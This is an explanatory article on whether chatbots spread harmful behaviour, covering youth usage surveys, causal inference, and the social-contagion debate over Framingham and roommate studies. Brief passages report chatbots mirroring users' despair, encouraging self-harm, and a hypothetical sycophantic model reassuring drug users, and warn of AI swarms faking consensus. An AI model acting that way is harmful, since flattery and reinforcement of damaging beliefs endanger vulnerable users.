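# Can it be shown that chatbots cause harmful behaviours to spread?

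## What the claim that chatbots spread harmful behaviour means

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The chatbots in wide use since late 2022 run on large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text to continue what a user has written. General chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, help with tasks such as homework and tax forms. Other services, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer characters to befriend, date or act out stories with. Some people have harmed themselves, misused drugs or taken grave risks after long conversations with chatbots, and plaintiffs now allege in lawsuits that the chatbots were a cause. Some people also fear that such behaviour spreads from one user to another, or from users to the people around them.

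An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to any AI system that gives a person companionship, whatever its designer intended, so ChatGPT is a companion for someone who confides in it every night. Users' stated reasons for using chatbots are a poor guide to whether they treat one as a companion. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% mentioned a friend, a companion, a romantic partner or something similar when asked to describe the relationship in their own words.

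Social bots are automated accounts that post on a social network, often passing as people. Allem, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *E-Cigarette Surveillance With Social Media Data*, describe bot profiles with a name, a location and a photograph. Unlike someone using ChatGPT, someone reading a social bot's posts may not know that they come from a machine.

The most useful figures on young people's emotional use of chatbots come from RAND, an American research organisation. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, JAMA Pediatrics, 2026) reports a survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, conducted in November 2025. Of the respondents, 19.2% had at some time asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which scales up to about 8.2 million people. Almost two-thirds of these chatbot users had told nobody.

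RAND's previous survey put the share of young people who sought mental health advice from chatbots at 13.1%. RAND's press release, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), reports a rise of more than 40% in a year. The interval was nearer nine months, since *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) used fieldwork from February and March 2025. The wording also changed a little. Among those who sought advice, the proportion doing so at least monthly fell from 65.5% in the earlier survey to 42.8% in the later one, so these regular users made up between 8% and 9% of all young people both times. The growth seems to be almost entirely among occasional users. If harm comes mainly from long and repeated conversations, the exposure of most concern may hardly have grown.

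Other surveys give very different numbers. In February 2026, 10% of American adults used chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among adults under 30, the shares were 20% and 7%, according to the centre's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion. The figures range from nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England, who had turned to chatbots for mental health support (Sandle, *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, 2026), to 72% of American teenagers, who had tried an AI companion at least once (Common Sense Media, *Nearly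 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*). The survey questions differ too much for this gap to be read as a difference between countries. Any estimate of harm among users therefore depends on who is counted as a user.

### Four claims under one word

When people say that chatbots spread harmful behaviour, they may mean any of four things:

1. The direct claim: a chatbot changes the behaviour of the person using it.
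2. The broadcast claim: one chatbot does this to many users at once, as a television programme might.
3. The spillover claim: a user passes the behaviour on to people who never used the chatbot.
4. The social-bot claim: automated accounts spread the behaviour through a network by acting as peers.

Suppose a young man tells his AI companion every night that his life is pointless. The replies mirror him, meaning that they repeat his mood back to him, and after some weeks he harms himself. The direct claim is that he would not have done so without those replies. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) describes a possible mechanism, a feedback loop in which a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable user's biases reinforce each other, hardening false or damaging beliefs and deepening the user's isolation. Zhang and colleagues cite documented incidents of chatbots encouraging self-harm, but a record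 of what a chatbot wrote doesn't establish what the user did because of it.

The broadcast claim adds that a chatbot can cause the same harmful behaviour in many people at once. Suppose a company adjusts its model to be more agreeable, and the new version reassures people who ask whether their drug use is getting out of hand. Thousands of strangers might then use more, without any of them having influenced another. Epidemiologists would compare this to a contaminated well rather than to influenza, which spreads from person to person, although a map of the cases could look much the same. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in 2025, according to *Technological folie à deux*, so a change that harmed one user in a million would harm 700 people, too scattered for any single doctor to notice. Individual users can broadcast too. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots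 on Character.AI* (2025) explains that users of the site create bots that others then chat with, so a bot made by one person can reach many.

Spillover would occur if, for example, a girl started taking dangerous dares after talking them over with an AI companion, and two classmates who had never opened the app copied her. Only spillover is contagion in the strict sense, in which one person's behaviour causes another person to take up the same behaviour. It is also hard to prove, partly because friends tend to be alike before either influences the other (homophily). Knox and colleagues raise the possibility in principle. They note that friends and family already pass on influence from people one has never met, and that AI companions would become new nodes in the same networks. They offer this as a reason for research and have not measured it. Whether spillover occurs matters because without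 it the harm is limited to users, however many there are.

Evidence on the social-bot claim goes back further. Allem and colleagues collected about 6.2 million Twitter posts about e-cigarettes between December 2016 and April 2017, removed the spam, and used software to tell bots from people. The odds of a hashtag being #quitsmoking were 2.27 times as high for bots as for humans, and hashtags for newly launched devices were also relatively more common among bots. The review *Linguistic Methodologies to Surveil the Leading Causes of Mortality* lists a later study, also led by Allem, in which social bots regularly made health claims about cannabis. Both studies document what bots posted, but neither measured whether readers took up vaping or cannabis. Language models should make more convincing fake peers than the bots of 2017, and Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms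 can threaten democracy*, warn of coordinated AI agents that infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus. They are concerned with politics, but a false impression that everybody takes some drug would presumably work in the same way, if it works at all.

Proving one of these claims does little to support the others. Proof that a companion chatbot drove one man to self-harm would not support the spillover claim, and a network of bots promoting vaping is not evidence about ChatGPT.

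### What it means to cause a harm

All four claims are causal, and a causal claim compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians write this with two quantities for each person. Let Y(1) be the person's outcome with the chatbot and Y(0) the outcome without it, and score the outcome 1 if the person harms themselves within a year and 0 if not. The effect of the chatbot on that person is

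Y(1) − Y(0).

A result of 1 means that the chatbot caused the harm, 0 means that it made no difference, and −1 means that it prevented a harm. The last possibility is worth taking seriously, since Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that chatbots can reduce loneliness and even help to prevent suicide. The average effect for a group is the average of this difference across its members.

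Nobody can observe both quantities for the same person. Once the young man has used his companion, Y(0) is a counterfactual: what would have happened to him without the exposure, which no chat log or autopsy can record. More data about him may improve a guess at Y(0) but can't make it certain.

Randomisation avoids this problem for groups. If researchers toss a coin to decide who gets the chatbot, the two groups will be alike on average in everything that came before the toss, including things nobody measured. The outcomes in the group without the chatbot can then be used to estimate what would have happened to the other group without it, and the difference between the two groups' outcomes estimates the chatbot's average effect.

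That average can be small, or even zero, when a chatbot harms some people and protects others. In an invented group of 10,000 lonely young people, 30 will harm themselves with or without a chatbot, 12 only if they have one, and 8 only if they do not. There are 42 cases with the chatbot and 38 without it, so the average effect is 4 in 10,000 and the relative risk, the risk among the exposed divided by the risk among the unexposed, is about 1.1. Chance aside, a perfect trial would reveal those two totals, but not that the chatbot harmed 12 people and protected 8. If it had protected as many as it harmed, the trial would have shown no average effect.

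The simple calculation also assumes that one person's chatbot use doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. If the spillover claim is true, that assumption is false. Participants with the chatbot may influence friends in the comparison group, so that both groups get worse and the difference between them shrinks. To detect spillover, researchers have to randomise whole schools or circles of friends, or follow up the people around each participant.

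### Compared with what?

"Without the chatbot" is ambiguous. Knox and colleagues define harm against two alternatives, a world without the AI companion and a world in which its makers designed it more responsibly. A person is harmed if they would have been better off in either one. In their example, a companion that behaves jealously and discourages its user from seeing other people harms the user by isolating them, if a better-designed companion would not have done so.

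The two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that in some group 40 people would harm themselves with no chatbot, 35 with the present one and 30 with a safer version. The present chatbot prevents five cases compared with no chatbot, but is responsible for five compared with the safer version. Someone deciding whether to ban the product needs the first comparison, and someone deciding whether the company should have built it differently needs the second. Even a well-run trial that compares a chatbot with no chatbot cannot answer the design question.

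Knox and colleagues do not count a mere failure to benefit someone as harm, which makes the definition hard to apply when a safer version of a chatbot would have steered a user towards help and the present one did not. That outcome could be described as a harm done or a benefit withheld. The measured difference between the two versions is the same under either description, so statistics cannot settle which is right.

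### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

Most evidence about chatbots comes from comparing people who chose to use one with people who did not, rather than from assigning people at random. Three problems can make such a comparison show a difference when the chatbot has no effect, or hide an effect that exists.

Confounding means that a common cause makes two things occur together although neither causes the other. A man who loses his job may start drinking heavily and also start talking to a chatbot through the night. His chatbot use and his drinking will appear linked, but taking the chatbot away would not change his drinking.

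People choose whether to use a chatbot, so users already differ from non-users before they start, a problem called self-selection. In RAND's later survey, 27.7% of people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health had asked a chatbot for advice, compared with 19.2% of all respondents. McBain and colleagues still found this link after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and place. One would therefore expect a higher rate of self-harm among such users even if the chatbot were harmless.

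Reverse causation means that the supposed effect produces the supposed cause, as when distress leads somebody to use a chatbot. A survey taken at a single moment cannot show which came first. In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gault reports that the researchers said they could not determine whether loneliness led them to use AI, AI use affected their social lives, or other circumstances explained both.

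Even with these problems solved, showing that chatbots cause harm in a group would not show that a chatbot harmed a particular person. General causation is the claim that an exposure can cause a kind of harm in some people. Individual causation, which lawyers call specific causation, is the claim that it caused the harm in one particular person. In the invented group of 10,000, general causation is true, because 12 people harmed themselves who otherwise would not have. But 42 people harmed themselves in all, and 30 of them would have done so without the chatbot. If one of the 42 is chosen at random, the chance that the chatbot was the cause is 12 in 42, or 29%. Researchers who had only the trial's totals would see an excess of 4 cases in 42 and might put the chance at 10%.

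## Contagion in observed social networks

If harm spreads from chatbot users to people who have never used one, it spreads by contagion between people. Researchers have argued for almost twenty years, at first about obesity, over whether they can detect such contagion just by observing a social network.

Christakis and Fowler (2007), in *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years*, used data from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed people from a town in Massachusetts since 1948. To avoid losing touch with participants, the study's staff kept handwritten sheets naming each person's relatives and at least one close friend. Christakis and Fowler used these sheets to build a computerised network of 12,067 people, with repeated weight measurements between 1971 and 2003. The family ties were nearly complete, but the friendships were sparse. Of the 5,124 people at the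 centre of the analysis, only 45% had a friend who also took part in the study.

Obese people formed clusters in this network. To test whether chance could explain the clusters, Christakis and Fowler kept the ties fixed and randomly reassigned obesity among the members many times. Compared with these shuffled networks, the risk of obesity in the real network was about 45% higher for people directly connected to an obese person, 20% higher at two steps and 10% higher at three. At four steps, the risk was no higher.

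A cluster can form without any contagion. People may choose friends who are like themselves (homophily), or friends may live in the same surroundings and respond to them in the same way. To separate these explanations from influence, Christakis and Fowler turned to a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from several others. Let Y be 1 if somebody is obese and 0 if not, let *i* be the person of interest and *j* a friend or relative, and let *t* and *t*+1 be two successive examinations. The regression is

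log-odds of Yᵢ(t+1) = a + b₁Yᵢ(t) + b₂Yⱼ(t+1) + b₃Yⱼ(t) + age, sex, education and date.

The term with b₁ controls for the person's own earlier weight, and therefore for genes and other lasting dispositions. The term with b₃ controls for the friend's earlier weight, in case obese people seek each other out. After these controls, b₂ measures the link between the friend's current weight and the person's own, which Christakis and Fowler interpret as influence.

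A person's chance of becoming obese rose by 57% (95% confidence interval 6% to 123%) if someone they had named as a friend became obese. The increase was 171% (59% to 326%) if both had named each other. It was 40% between adult siblings and 37% between spouses, and there was no effect between immediate neighbours.

Papers on smoking (2008), alcohol (2010), happiness, loneliness and depression followed from the same data. In *Social Contagion Theory*, a defence of the whole programme, Christakis and Fowler (2011) point out that their methods did not detect contagion in everything they studied, since cancer screening and sexual orientation did not appear to spread. Drug use clustered far more strongly than obesity. In *The Spread of Sleep Loss Influences Drug Use in Adolescent Social Networks*, Mednick, Christakis and Fowler (2010) used a survey of American adolescents and found that a teenager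 was 190% more likely to use marijuana if a friend did, and 11% more likely if someone four steps away did. These figures measure clustering before any attempt to remove the effect of homophily, and teenagers who use marijuana have obvious reasons to make friends with others who do.

### The argument from who named whom

The regression cannot by itself exclude shared surroundings. If a fast-food restaurant opens nearby, two friends may gain weight together although neither has influenced the other. Christakis and Fowler addressed this by using the direction of friendships in the Framingham records, where one person may name another who does not name them back. A new restaurant should affect both friends regardless of who named whom, whereas influence should flow mainly from the person named to the person who named them, because people presumably look up to the friends they name. They reported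 this pattern, with a 57% increase in the risk of obesity when the person had named the friend and no statistically significant effect when only the friend had named the person.

They also sorted connected pairs into six groups by how far apart the two people lived. People in the most distant group, who lived an average of 471 miles apart, resembled each other in obesity as much as people in the closest group. A shared local influence, such as a nearby restaurant, cannot explain the resemblance between people who live that far apart.

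The statistics are weaker than this summary suggests. Lyons (2010), in *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis*, noted that the estimate for friends who named the person but were not named in return was 13%, not zero, with an interval that seems to run from −28% to 68%. The 13% and 57% estimates each lie inside the other's interval, so the data do not establish that the two effects differ. Christakis and Fowler reply that the same ordering, with mutual friends highest, recurs across many outcomes and in two data sets, which would be unlikely by chance. This is a fair answer to the objection that the ordering arose by chance, but it would not rule out some other cause that produces the same ordering in every network.

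Lyons also argued that the finding about distance counts against influence. If friends who rarely meet resemble each other as much as friends who live next door, that counts against both shared surroundings and influence. Homophily fits the finding well, because friends stay alike after one of them moves away.

### Acne, headaches and height

One way to test a method for detecting contagion is to apply it to traits that should not spread between friends. Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, ran similar regressions on adolescents and found apparent contagion of all three traits. The odds of having acne were 1.62 times as high if a friend had it (95% interval 0.91 to 2.89), and the odds of headaches were 1.47 times as high if a friend had them (0.93 to 2.33). A person's height appeared to increase by about a fifth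 of a friend's height. After adjustment for the environment, the results shrank and were no longer statistically significant. *Can longitudinal generalized estimating equation models distinguish network influence and homophily?*, which tests this kind of regression on simulated networks, describes the adjustment as a separate baseline for each school.

Christakis and Fowler object that the confidence intervals for acne and headaches are consistent with no effect, so the method had not gone wrong. They also say that the effects were much smaller than those for obesity. That is hard to see from an odds ratio of 1.62, although odds and risks are not on the same scale. Their most interesting reply is that such things might really spread a little. The teenagers reported their own symptoms, and someone whose friend complains of headaches may start to notice and mention their own. If that is right,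 acne and headaches are poor test cases. But it also means that a survey can find contagion in what people report when the condition itself has not spread, which matters for any study that asks young people whether they have harmed themselves.

### The reflection problem

In 1993 the economist Charles Manski had already shown why a related question has no answer in a simple regression. Suppose that a pupil's drinking *y* depends on the average drinking *m* in the class, on the pupil's own home background *x*, and on the average background *x̄* of the classmates:

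y = a + βm + γx̄ + δx + chance.

Here β is contagion and γ is the effect of being among pupils from certain homes. Averaging both sides over the class gives m = a + βm + (γ + δ)x̄, and therefore

m = [a + (γ + δ)x̄] / (1 − β).

The class's average drinking is thus an exact function of its average background, so a regression cannot estimate separate coefficients for the two. It can estimate only δ and a combined effect of x̄, equal to (γ + βδ)/(1 − β). If both estimates are 1, contagion might be strong (β = 0.5) with no effect of classmates' backgrounds (γ = 0), or there might be no contagion (β = 0) and a background effect of γ = 1. Adding more pupils would not help distinguish these cases, because both produce the same data.

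Manski's result concerns the average of a group. One might hope that data on who is friends with whom would supply the missing information, and the Framingham regression relies on something like this assumption.

The standard method for fitting such a regression requires many groups of observations that are independent of each other. Lyons observes that each group here is one participant, while the study aims to show that participants depend on each other. Lee and Ogburn have since shown that dependence within a network can create false associations. For example, if 1,000 people belong to ten closed circles of 100, and everyone in a circle has the same habits, there are only ten independent observations. Two unrelated habits would then typically have a chance correlation of about 0.32. If all 1,000 people were independent, it would be about 0.03, so software that assumes independence would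 report a correlation of 0.32 as overwhelming evidence that the habits are related.

Lyons also found a fault in the model itself. Christakis and Fowler wrote one equation for each tie, so a person with two friends has two equations for the same risk of obesity. If one friend is obese and the other is not, the equations generally give different risks, and Lyons proves that the whole system is consistent only if b₂, the supposed influence, is zero. In reply, Christakis and Fowler point to other versions of the analysis rather than repairing the equations. In those versions, a friend's change between two examinations predicts the person's change in the *following* interval, so the cause at least comes before the effect. These versions have less statistical power, but Christakis and Fowler report that they typically give positive effects of similar size.

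### A hidden trait behind both friendship and behaviour

The most general objection would hold even with faultless statistics and unlimited data. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate it with a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Joey's friend Ian may jump because Joey's example inspired him. Or both may have a taste for thrills, which made them friends through a love of roller-coasters and also leads them to jump off bridges. Shalizi and Thomas call the second explanation latent homophily, meaning homophily on a trait that the researcher has not observed.

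They set out the argument as a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Each boy's taste for thrills has one arrow to his own jumping and another to the friendship, and his past behaviour has an arrow to his later behaviour. The question is whether there is also an arrow from Joey's jump yesterday to Ian's jump today.

Arrows run from each boy's taste for thrills to their friendship, which makes the friendship a collider. In the population at large, a collider transmits no association, so a stranger's love of thrills is no evidence about Ian's. But given that Ian and Joey are friends, evidence that Joey loves thrills makes it more likely that Ian does too. A study that looks only at pairs of friends therefore opens a path from Joey's jump back to Joey's taste for thrills, across the friendship to Ian's taste for thrills, and forward to Ian's jump. This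 path correlates the two jumps without any influence between the boys, and a regression will pick up the correlation.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of all teenagers are thrill-seekers, who each have a 30% chance of taking a dangerous dare in any given year, and the other half are cautious, with a 5% chance. Nobody influences anybody else, and in 80% of friendships both friends are the same type. The table covers 10,000 pairs of a person and a friend.

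| Type of pair | Pairs | Friend took a dare in year 1 | Person then did in year 2 | Friend took none in year 1 | Person then did in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both thrill-seekers | 4,000 | 1,200 | 360 | 2,800 | 840 |
| Both cautious | 4,000 | 200 | 10 | 3,800 | 190 |
| Only the person a thrill-seeker | 1,000 | 50 | 15 | 950 | 285 |
| Only the friend a thrill-seeker | 1,000 | 300 | 15 | 700 | 35 |
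| All pairs | 10,000 | 1,750 | 400 | 8,250 | 1,350 |

Among people whose friend took a dare, 400 of 1,750 (22.9%) took one themselves the next year. Among the others, 1,350 of 8,250 (16.4%) did. The first group's risk is 40% higher, even though there was no contagion. If people were paired with random strangers instead of friends, both rates would be 17.5%.

Controlling for earlier behaviour does not fix the comparison. Suppose the researcher keeps only pairs in which neither teenager took a dare in year 1, and tests whether a person is more likely to start in year 2 if the friend also starts that year. The Framingham regression in effect does the same. The rate is 20.5% when the friend starts and 13.5% when the friend does not, so the apparent effect grows to 52%. A year without a dare is a poor measure of caution, because most thrill-seekers also take none in a given year. If the researcher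 could identify the thrill-seekers, the effect would vanish, because the friend's behaviour makes no difference within each type.

Shalizi and Thomas prove that this holds in general. While the trait is hidden, different mixtures of homophily and contagion can produce exactly the same observations, and no statistical technique can distinguish them without further assumptions. Even assuming that every relationship in the graph is linear is not sufficient. Measuring either the part of the trait that shapes friendships or the part that shapes behaviour would be enough, since either one blocks the path. Statistics cannot establish whether a study has done so; that requires knowledge of the subject studied, such as teenagers or obesity.

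The same path could create apparent spillover from chatbots. If unhappy teenagers befriend one another, and unhappiness makes them more likely both to confide in a chatbot and to harm themselves, then the friends of chatbot users will harm themselves more often than average, even if no chatbot has affected anyone. In this case, the self-selection of users and the homophily of their friends would both inflate the apparent effect.

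The proof shows that the bias can exist and cannot be identified from the observations, but not how large it is in practice. Measuring its size requires an experiment.

### Why the direction of naming does not settle it

The argument from nominations was designed to rule out shared surroundings. It seems that it should also rule out hidden traits, because two friends are equally similar whichever of them named the other, but Lyons described a simple way homophily might still produce the pattern. In this model, people are points in a space, with similar people close together, and each person names the nearest other person as a friend. Pairs who name each other tend to be especially close together, so they resemble each other most, as in the Framingham data. This accounts for the strong result among mutual friends. It explains less of the gap between 57% and 13%, since the distance between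 two people doesn't depend on who named whom.

Shalizi and Thomas gave the missing reason why people named as friends would differ from those who name them. They simulated networks of 400 people, each with a hidden trait between 0 and 1. Similar people were more likely to know each other, and each person named one acquaintance as a friend, preferring people whose trait was near the middle of the scale. Each person's behaviour depended only on their own trait and their own past, not on other people.

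In this simulated world, someone who names a friend without being named back tends to have a more extreme trait than the friend. Because the relationship between trait and behaviour also varies along the trait's scale, the two people's behaviours do not predict each other equally well. Across 5,000 simulated networks, the average apparent effect of the named friend on the namer was 0.026, against 0.002 in the other direction. In about 77% of the networks, the named friend had the larger apparent effect, a pattern that Christakis and Fowler attribute to influence. Chance alone would produce it in half. The apparent effect was largest between mutual friends.

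Christakis and Fowler accept the logic but doubt that real networks meet the necessary conditions to any great extent. The asymmetry arises only if people who are named differ systematically in the hidden trait from those who name them, and if the trait's relation to behaviour also varies with the level of the trait. Schools may well meet the first condition, since popular pupils are named more often than they name others and probably differ from the rest in other ways too.

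Christakis and Fowler also cite a simulation by Iwashyna and colleagues in which simulated people chose friends by an unobservable trait related to the outcome. The regression still detected influence reliably and seldom produced false positives. The two simulations disagree because they make different assumptions, and neither shows which assumptions are closer to the truth for Framingham.

### What the replies have to assume

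A researcher who cannot measure the hidden trait can still ask how powerful it would have to be. Suppose that the trait multiplies the risk of a behaviour by *g*, and that a share p₁ of people whose friend took up the behaviour have the trait, against a share p₀ of the others. With no contagion at all, the trait would produce a relative risk of

[1 + (g − 1)p₁] / [1 + (g − 1)p₀].

If a trait triples the risk of obesity, and 60% of the first group have it against 20% of the second, the first group's risk will be 2.2/1.4, or 1.57, times the second's. That would account for the whole Framingham effect for named friends. A much weaker trait, which raises the risk by half and is found in 40% of the first group and 26% of the second, would be enough to bring the lower end of the confidence interval down to no effect.

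VanderWeele ran a similar sensitivity analysis on several of the published results. Christakis and Fowler quote him as finding the effects for obesity and for giving up smoking "reasonably robust" to hidden homophily and shared surroundings, those for happiness and loneliness somewhat less so, and those for acne, headaches and height easy to explain away. This is the best evidence that the Framingham findings are more than an artefact of the method. With this analysis, researchers don't have to assume that no hidden trait exists, but they still have to judge, using information from outside the data, that none is strong enough to explain the results.

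Elwert and Christakis found a way to measure homophily in their study of the widowhood effect, the rise in a person's risk of death after a spouse dies. They compared men's risk of death after a wife died with their risk after an ex-wife died. A man chose both women, so he should resemble both, but an ex-wife's death should have little effect on him. Any association between his risk and his ex-wife's death therefore estimates homophily, and any additional association with his wife's death is presumably influence. Shalizi and Thomas explain that the method requires homophily to be the same in both relationships and influence to be absent from one of them.

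In *Statistical Tests for Contagion in Observational Social Network Studies*, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2012) looked for a lower bound on the strength of contagion instead of estimating it exactly. If the bound is above zero, some contagion must be present, however many hidden traits there are. Suppose a behaviour is recorded at four examinations, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If a person's chance of changing depends only on fixed traits and their present state, the sequences 0010 and 0100 are equally likely, because both start at 0 and contain the same changes in a different order. Without contagion, this is true whatever a friend does, so when the friend's sequence is 0010, the person should show 0010 and 0100 equally often. If the sequence that matches the friend's is more common, hidden traits cannot be the reason.

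In simulations, the test correctly found no contagion in a version of Shalizi and Thomas's misleading network and detected it in a network where people did copy each other. In a preliminary analysis of the Framingham data, Ver Steeg and Galstyan could reject, with 99% confidence, the hypothesis that weight gain was not contagious.

The test assumes that people's chances of changing stay constant over time and that no outside event affects two friends at once. A local factory closure that led both to gain weight in the same years would also produce matching sequences. This is a real concern for smoking, where no combination of hidden traits and contagion, however strong, could account for the pattern. Ver Steeg and Galstyan suspect that changing smoking laws affected everyone at once. Chatbots pose the same problem, because a new version of a popular model reaches many friends on the same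 day.

Another approach is to infer the hidden trait from the network itself. If people befriend those like them, a network will tend to form clumps of similar people, so a person's clump is a clue to their trait. In *Return of "Homophily, Contagion, Confounding"*, Shalizi (2010) conjectured that adjusting for the clump might come close to adjusting for the trait. Later methods that infer hidden traits from ties rest on the same idea. They need the right model of how friendships form, and the pattern of friendships must carry enough information about the trait to block the path between the two friends' behaviours. Shalizi and Thomas warn that dividing people into separate communities, when they really belong to several at once, could make the bias worse. The method also needs plenty of recorded friendships, and Framingham has an average of 0.7 per person.

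## Experiments on contagion between people

Some American universities assign first-year roommates more or less at random, and researchers have used these assignments to measure what students pass on to one another. Random assignment removes the problem of hidden homophily, because students who share a taste for thrills cannot choose to live together.

Randomly assigned roommates still share surroundings and may influence each other, which creates the reflection problem. The better studies therefore test whether a student's outcome depends on what the roommate did before university, because neither the shared surroundings nor the student could have changed that.

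### Drinking

*Peer Effects and Alcohol Use among College Students* (Kremer and Levy, 2008) studied a large state university in the American Midwest. Of about 7,500 first-year students, 1,357 got their roommate through the housing lottery, and most of the rest had missed its deadline. The lottery took account of sex and of housing preferences, such as a non-smoking room, so Kremer and Levy compared only students of the same sex with the same preferences. In a survey before classes began, 15% of the sample said they had drunk alcohol frequently in the past year and 53% occasionally.

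The study had no data on drinking at university, so it used grades instead. Men whose roommate had drunk frequently before university had grade averages 0.28 points lower than men with a non-drinking roommate, and the gap was 0.26 points for men whose roommate had drunk occasionally. There was no detectable effect among women. The effect was largest near the bottom of the class, where an occasionally drinking roommate lowered the 10th percentile of men's grades by 0.53 points but barely changed the 90th. Men first assigned a frequent drinker were still 0.43 points behind in their second year, when only 17% of students lived with their first roommate. A lasting change in the student's own habits would explain this persistence better than noise from a roommate, since most students no longer shared a room with the same person.

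Men who had drunk frequently in high school lost 0.99 points if their roommate had too. This is one of the paper's least certain estimates, since it comes from a group of 75 men and its 95% interval runs from a loss of two points to no loss. Men who had not drunk in high school lost 0.45 points when they roomed with an occasional drinker, so the harm was not limited to men with a drinking history.

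*Peer Effects in Drug Use and Sex Among College Students* (Duncan, Boisjoly and Kremer, 2005) found that men who had binged on alcohol in high school binged much more at university if they were randomly assigned a roommate who had also binged in high school. Women showed no such effect, and students who had not binged before did not seem to pick up the habit. Marijuana use and sexual behaviour did not spread between roommates of either sex. The marijuana result strengthens the suspicion that teenage friends resemble each other in marijuana use largely because teenagers choose friends with similar habits, although roommates are not always friends.

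Later work also finds that drinking spreads, but results differ on who is susceptible. Eisenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Peer effects on risky behaviors*, found that binge drinking passed between assigned roommates of both sexes, whether or not the student had drunk before. By contrast, *Peer Influence on Aggressive Behavior, Smoking, and Sexual Behavior* (2016), which covers 2,059 randomly assigned roommates, reports that peer effects tended to be larger among students already predisposed to a behaviour. Roommates also influenced aggression more among men than among women. Together, the studies suggest that prior risk is a fairly good guide to who is affected, but that people without it can be affected too.

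### Self-injury and low mood

Eisenberg and colleagues also examined smoking, illicit drug use, gambling, multiple sexual partners, suicidal thoughts and self-injury without suicidal intent. They found little evidence that any of these spread between roommates, apart from tentative evidence that having a roommate who smoked made men more likely to smoke and women less likely.

For self-injury, this is the most relevant experimental result available, but it is easy to read too much into it. Self-injury is much rarer than binge drinking, so a study needs far more students to detect its spread. In a hypothetical study of 1,600 students, a tenth might have a roommate who has self-injured, and 5% of the rest might injure themselves during the year. If exposure raised the risk to 8%, about 13 exposed students would injure themselves instead of 8, and the study would miss the effect more often than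 not, even though a relative risk of 1.6 would matter a great deal. University students are also older than the teenagers people worry about most. Hofer (2024) cites several studies that support peer influence on self-injury and suicidal thoughts among adolescents, but those studies did not assign friends at random.

The results for mood are similar. *Social Contagion of Mental Health* (2013), an earlier paper by Eisenberg's group, responded directly to claims that happiness and depression are highly contagious. Among assigned roommates, the group found no significant contagion of mental health overall, no contagion of happiness, and modest evidence that anxiety and depression are contagious.

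A style of thinking may spread more readily than a mood. At the University of Notre Dame, the psychologists Gerald Haeffel and Jennifer Hames studied new students who had been randomly assigned roommates, which NPR's *Gloomy Thinking Can Be Contagious* (2013) calls a natural experiment that happens there every year. They measured how far students tended to interpret setbacks in ways that make depression more likely, and found that students moved towards their roommate's style within three months. Herbert reports in *Freshman Funk* that students who had picked up the harmful style had nearly twice the symptoms of depression at six months. Random assignment supports the finding that the style spread between roommates, but not the claim that it then caused the symptoms. Something else that happened in the autumn, such as a failed course or a break-up, could have caused both the harmful style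 and the later symptoms.

Effects are larger in studies where people's own choices helped determine who their peers were. *Understanding the role of depressive symptoms in academic outcomes* (2023) reports that depressive symptoms spread between roommates who became close. But closeness develops after students move in, and Eisenberg and colleagues found that earlier risky behaviour predicts which roommates become close friends. Selecting close pairs can therefore reintroduce homophily even when a lottery assigned the roommates. *Transmission of Mental Disorders in Adolescent Peer Networks* (2024) followed more than 700,000 pupils from 860 Finnish schools and found that those with a diagnosed peer were more likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis later, especially within a year. The study adjusted for parents' mental disorders and for area, but pupils were not randomly assigned to schools.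 It also measured diagnoses, which may rise because pupils who see a classmate get help become more willing to ask for it.

### Groups of troubled teenagers

If drinkers make each other worse, bringing them together is risky. Kremer and Levy calculated that pairing frequent drinkers with each other, and non-drinkers with each other, would leave men's average grades 0.36 points lower than mixed pairs would. Programmes for delinquent teenagers also routinely bring them together, because group treatment is cheaper.

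The American psychologist Thomas Dishion found evidence that group courses for at-risk teenagers can make their behaviour worse. *When Interventions Harm* (Dishion, McCord and Poulin, 1999) describes a trial that randomly allocated 119 at-risk adolescents, aged about 12, to a group course in self-control, a course for their parents, both or neither. Over the next three years, those who had attended the group course smoked more than the others, and their teachers reported more delinquent behaviour. Dishion's explanation was "deviancy training", in which one teenager describes breaking a rule and the others reward it by laughing. The sessions were recorded, and more deviancy training during unstructured moments predicted more smoking and delinquency later.

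The same paper drew on an older experiment, the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in Massachusetts. In 1939 its staff began tossing a coin to decide which boy in each matched pair would receive years of counselling and other help. When Joan McCord traced the boys three decades later, the treated ones had done worse on several measures, including repeated crime and early death. The excess was mostly among boys the programme had sent to summer camp more than once. That fits peer contagion, but staff, not the coin, chose who went to camp, and they may have sent the boys with the worst homes.

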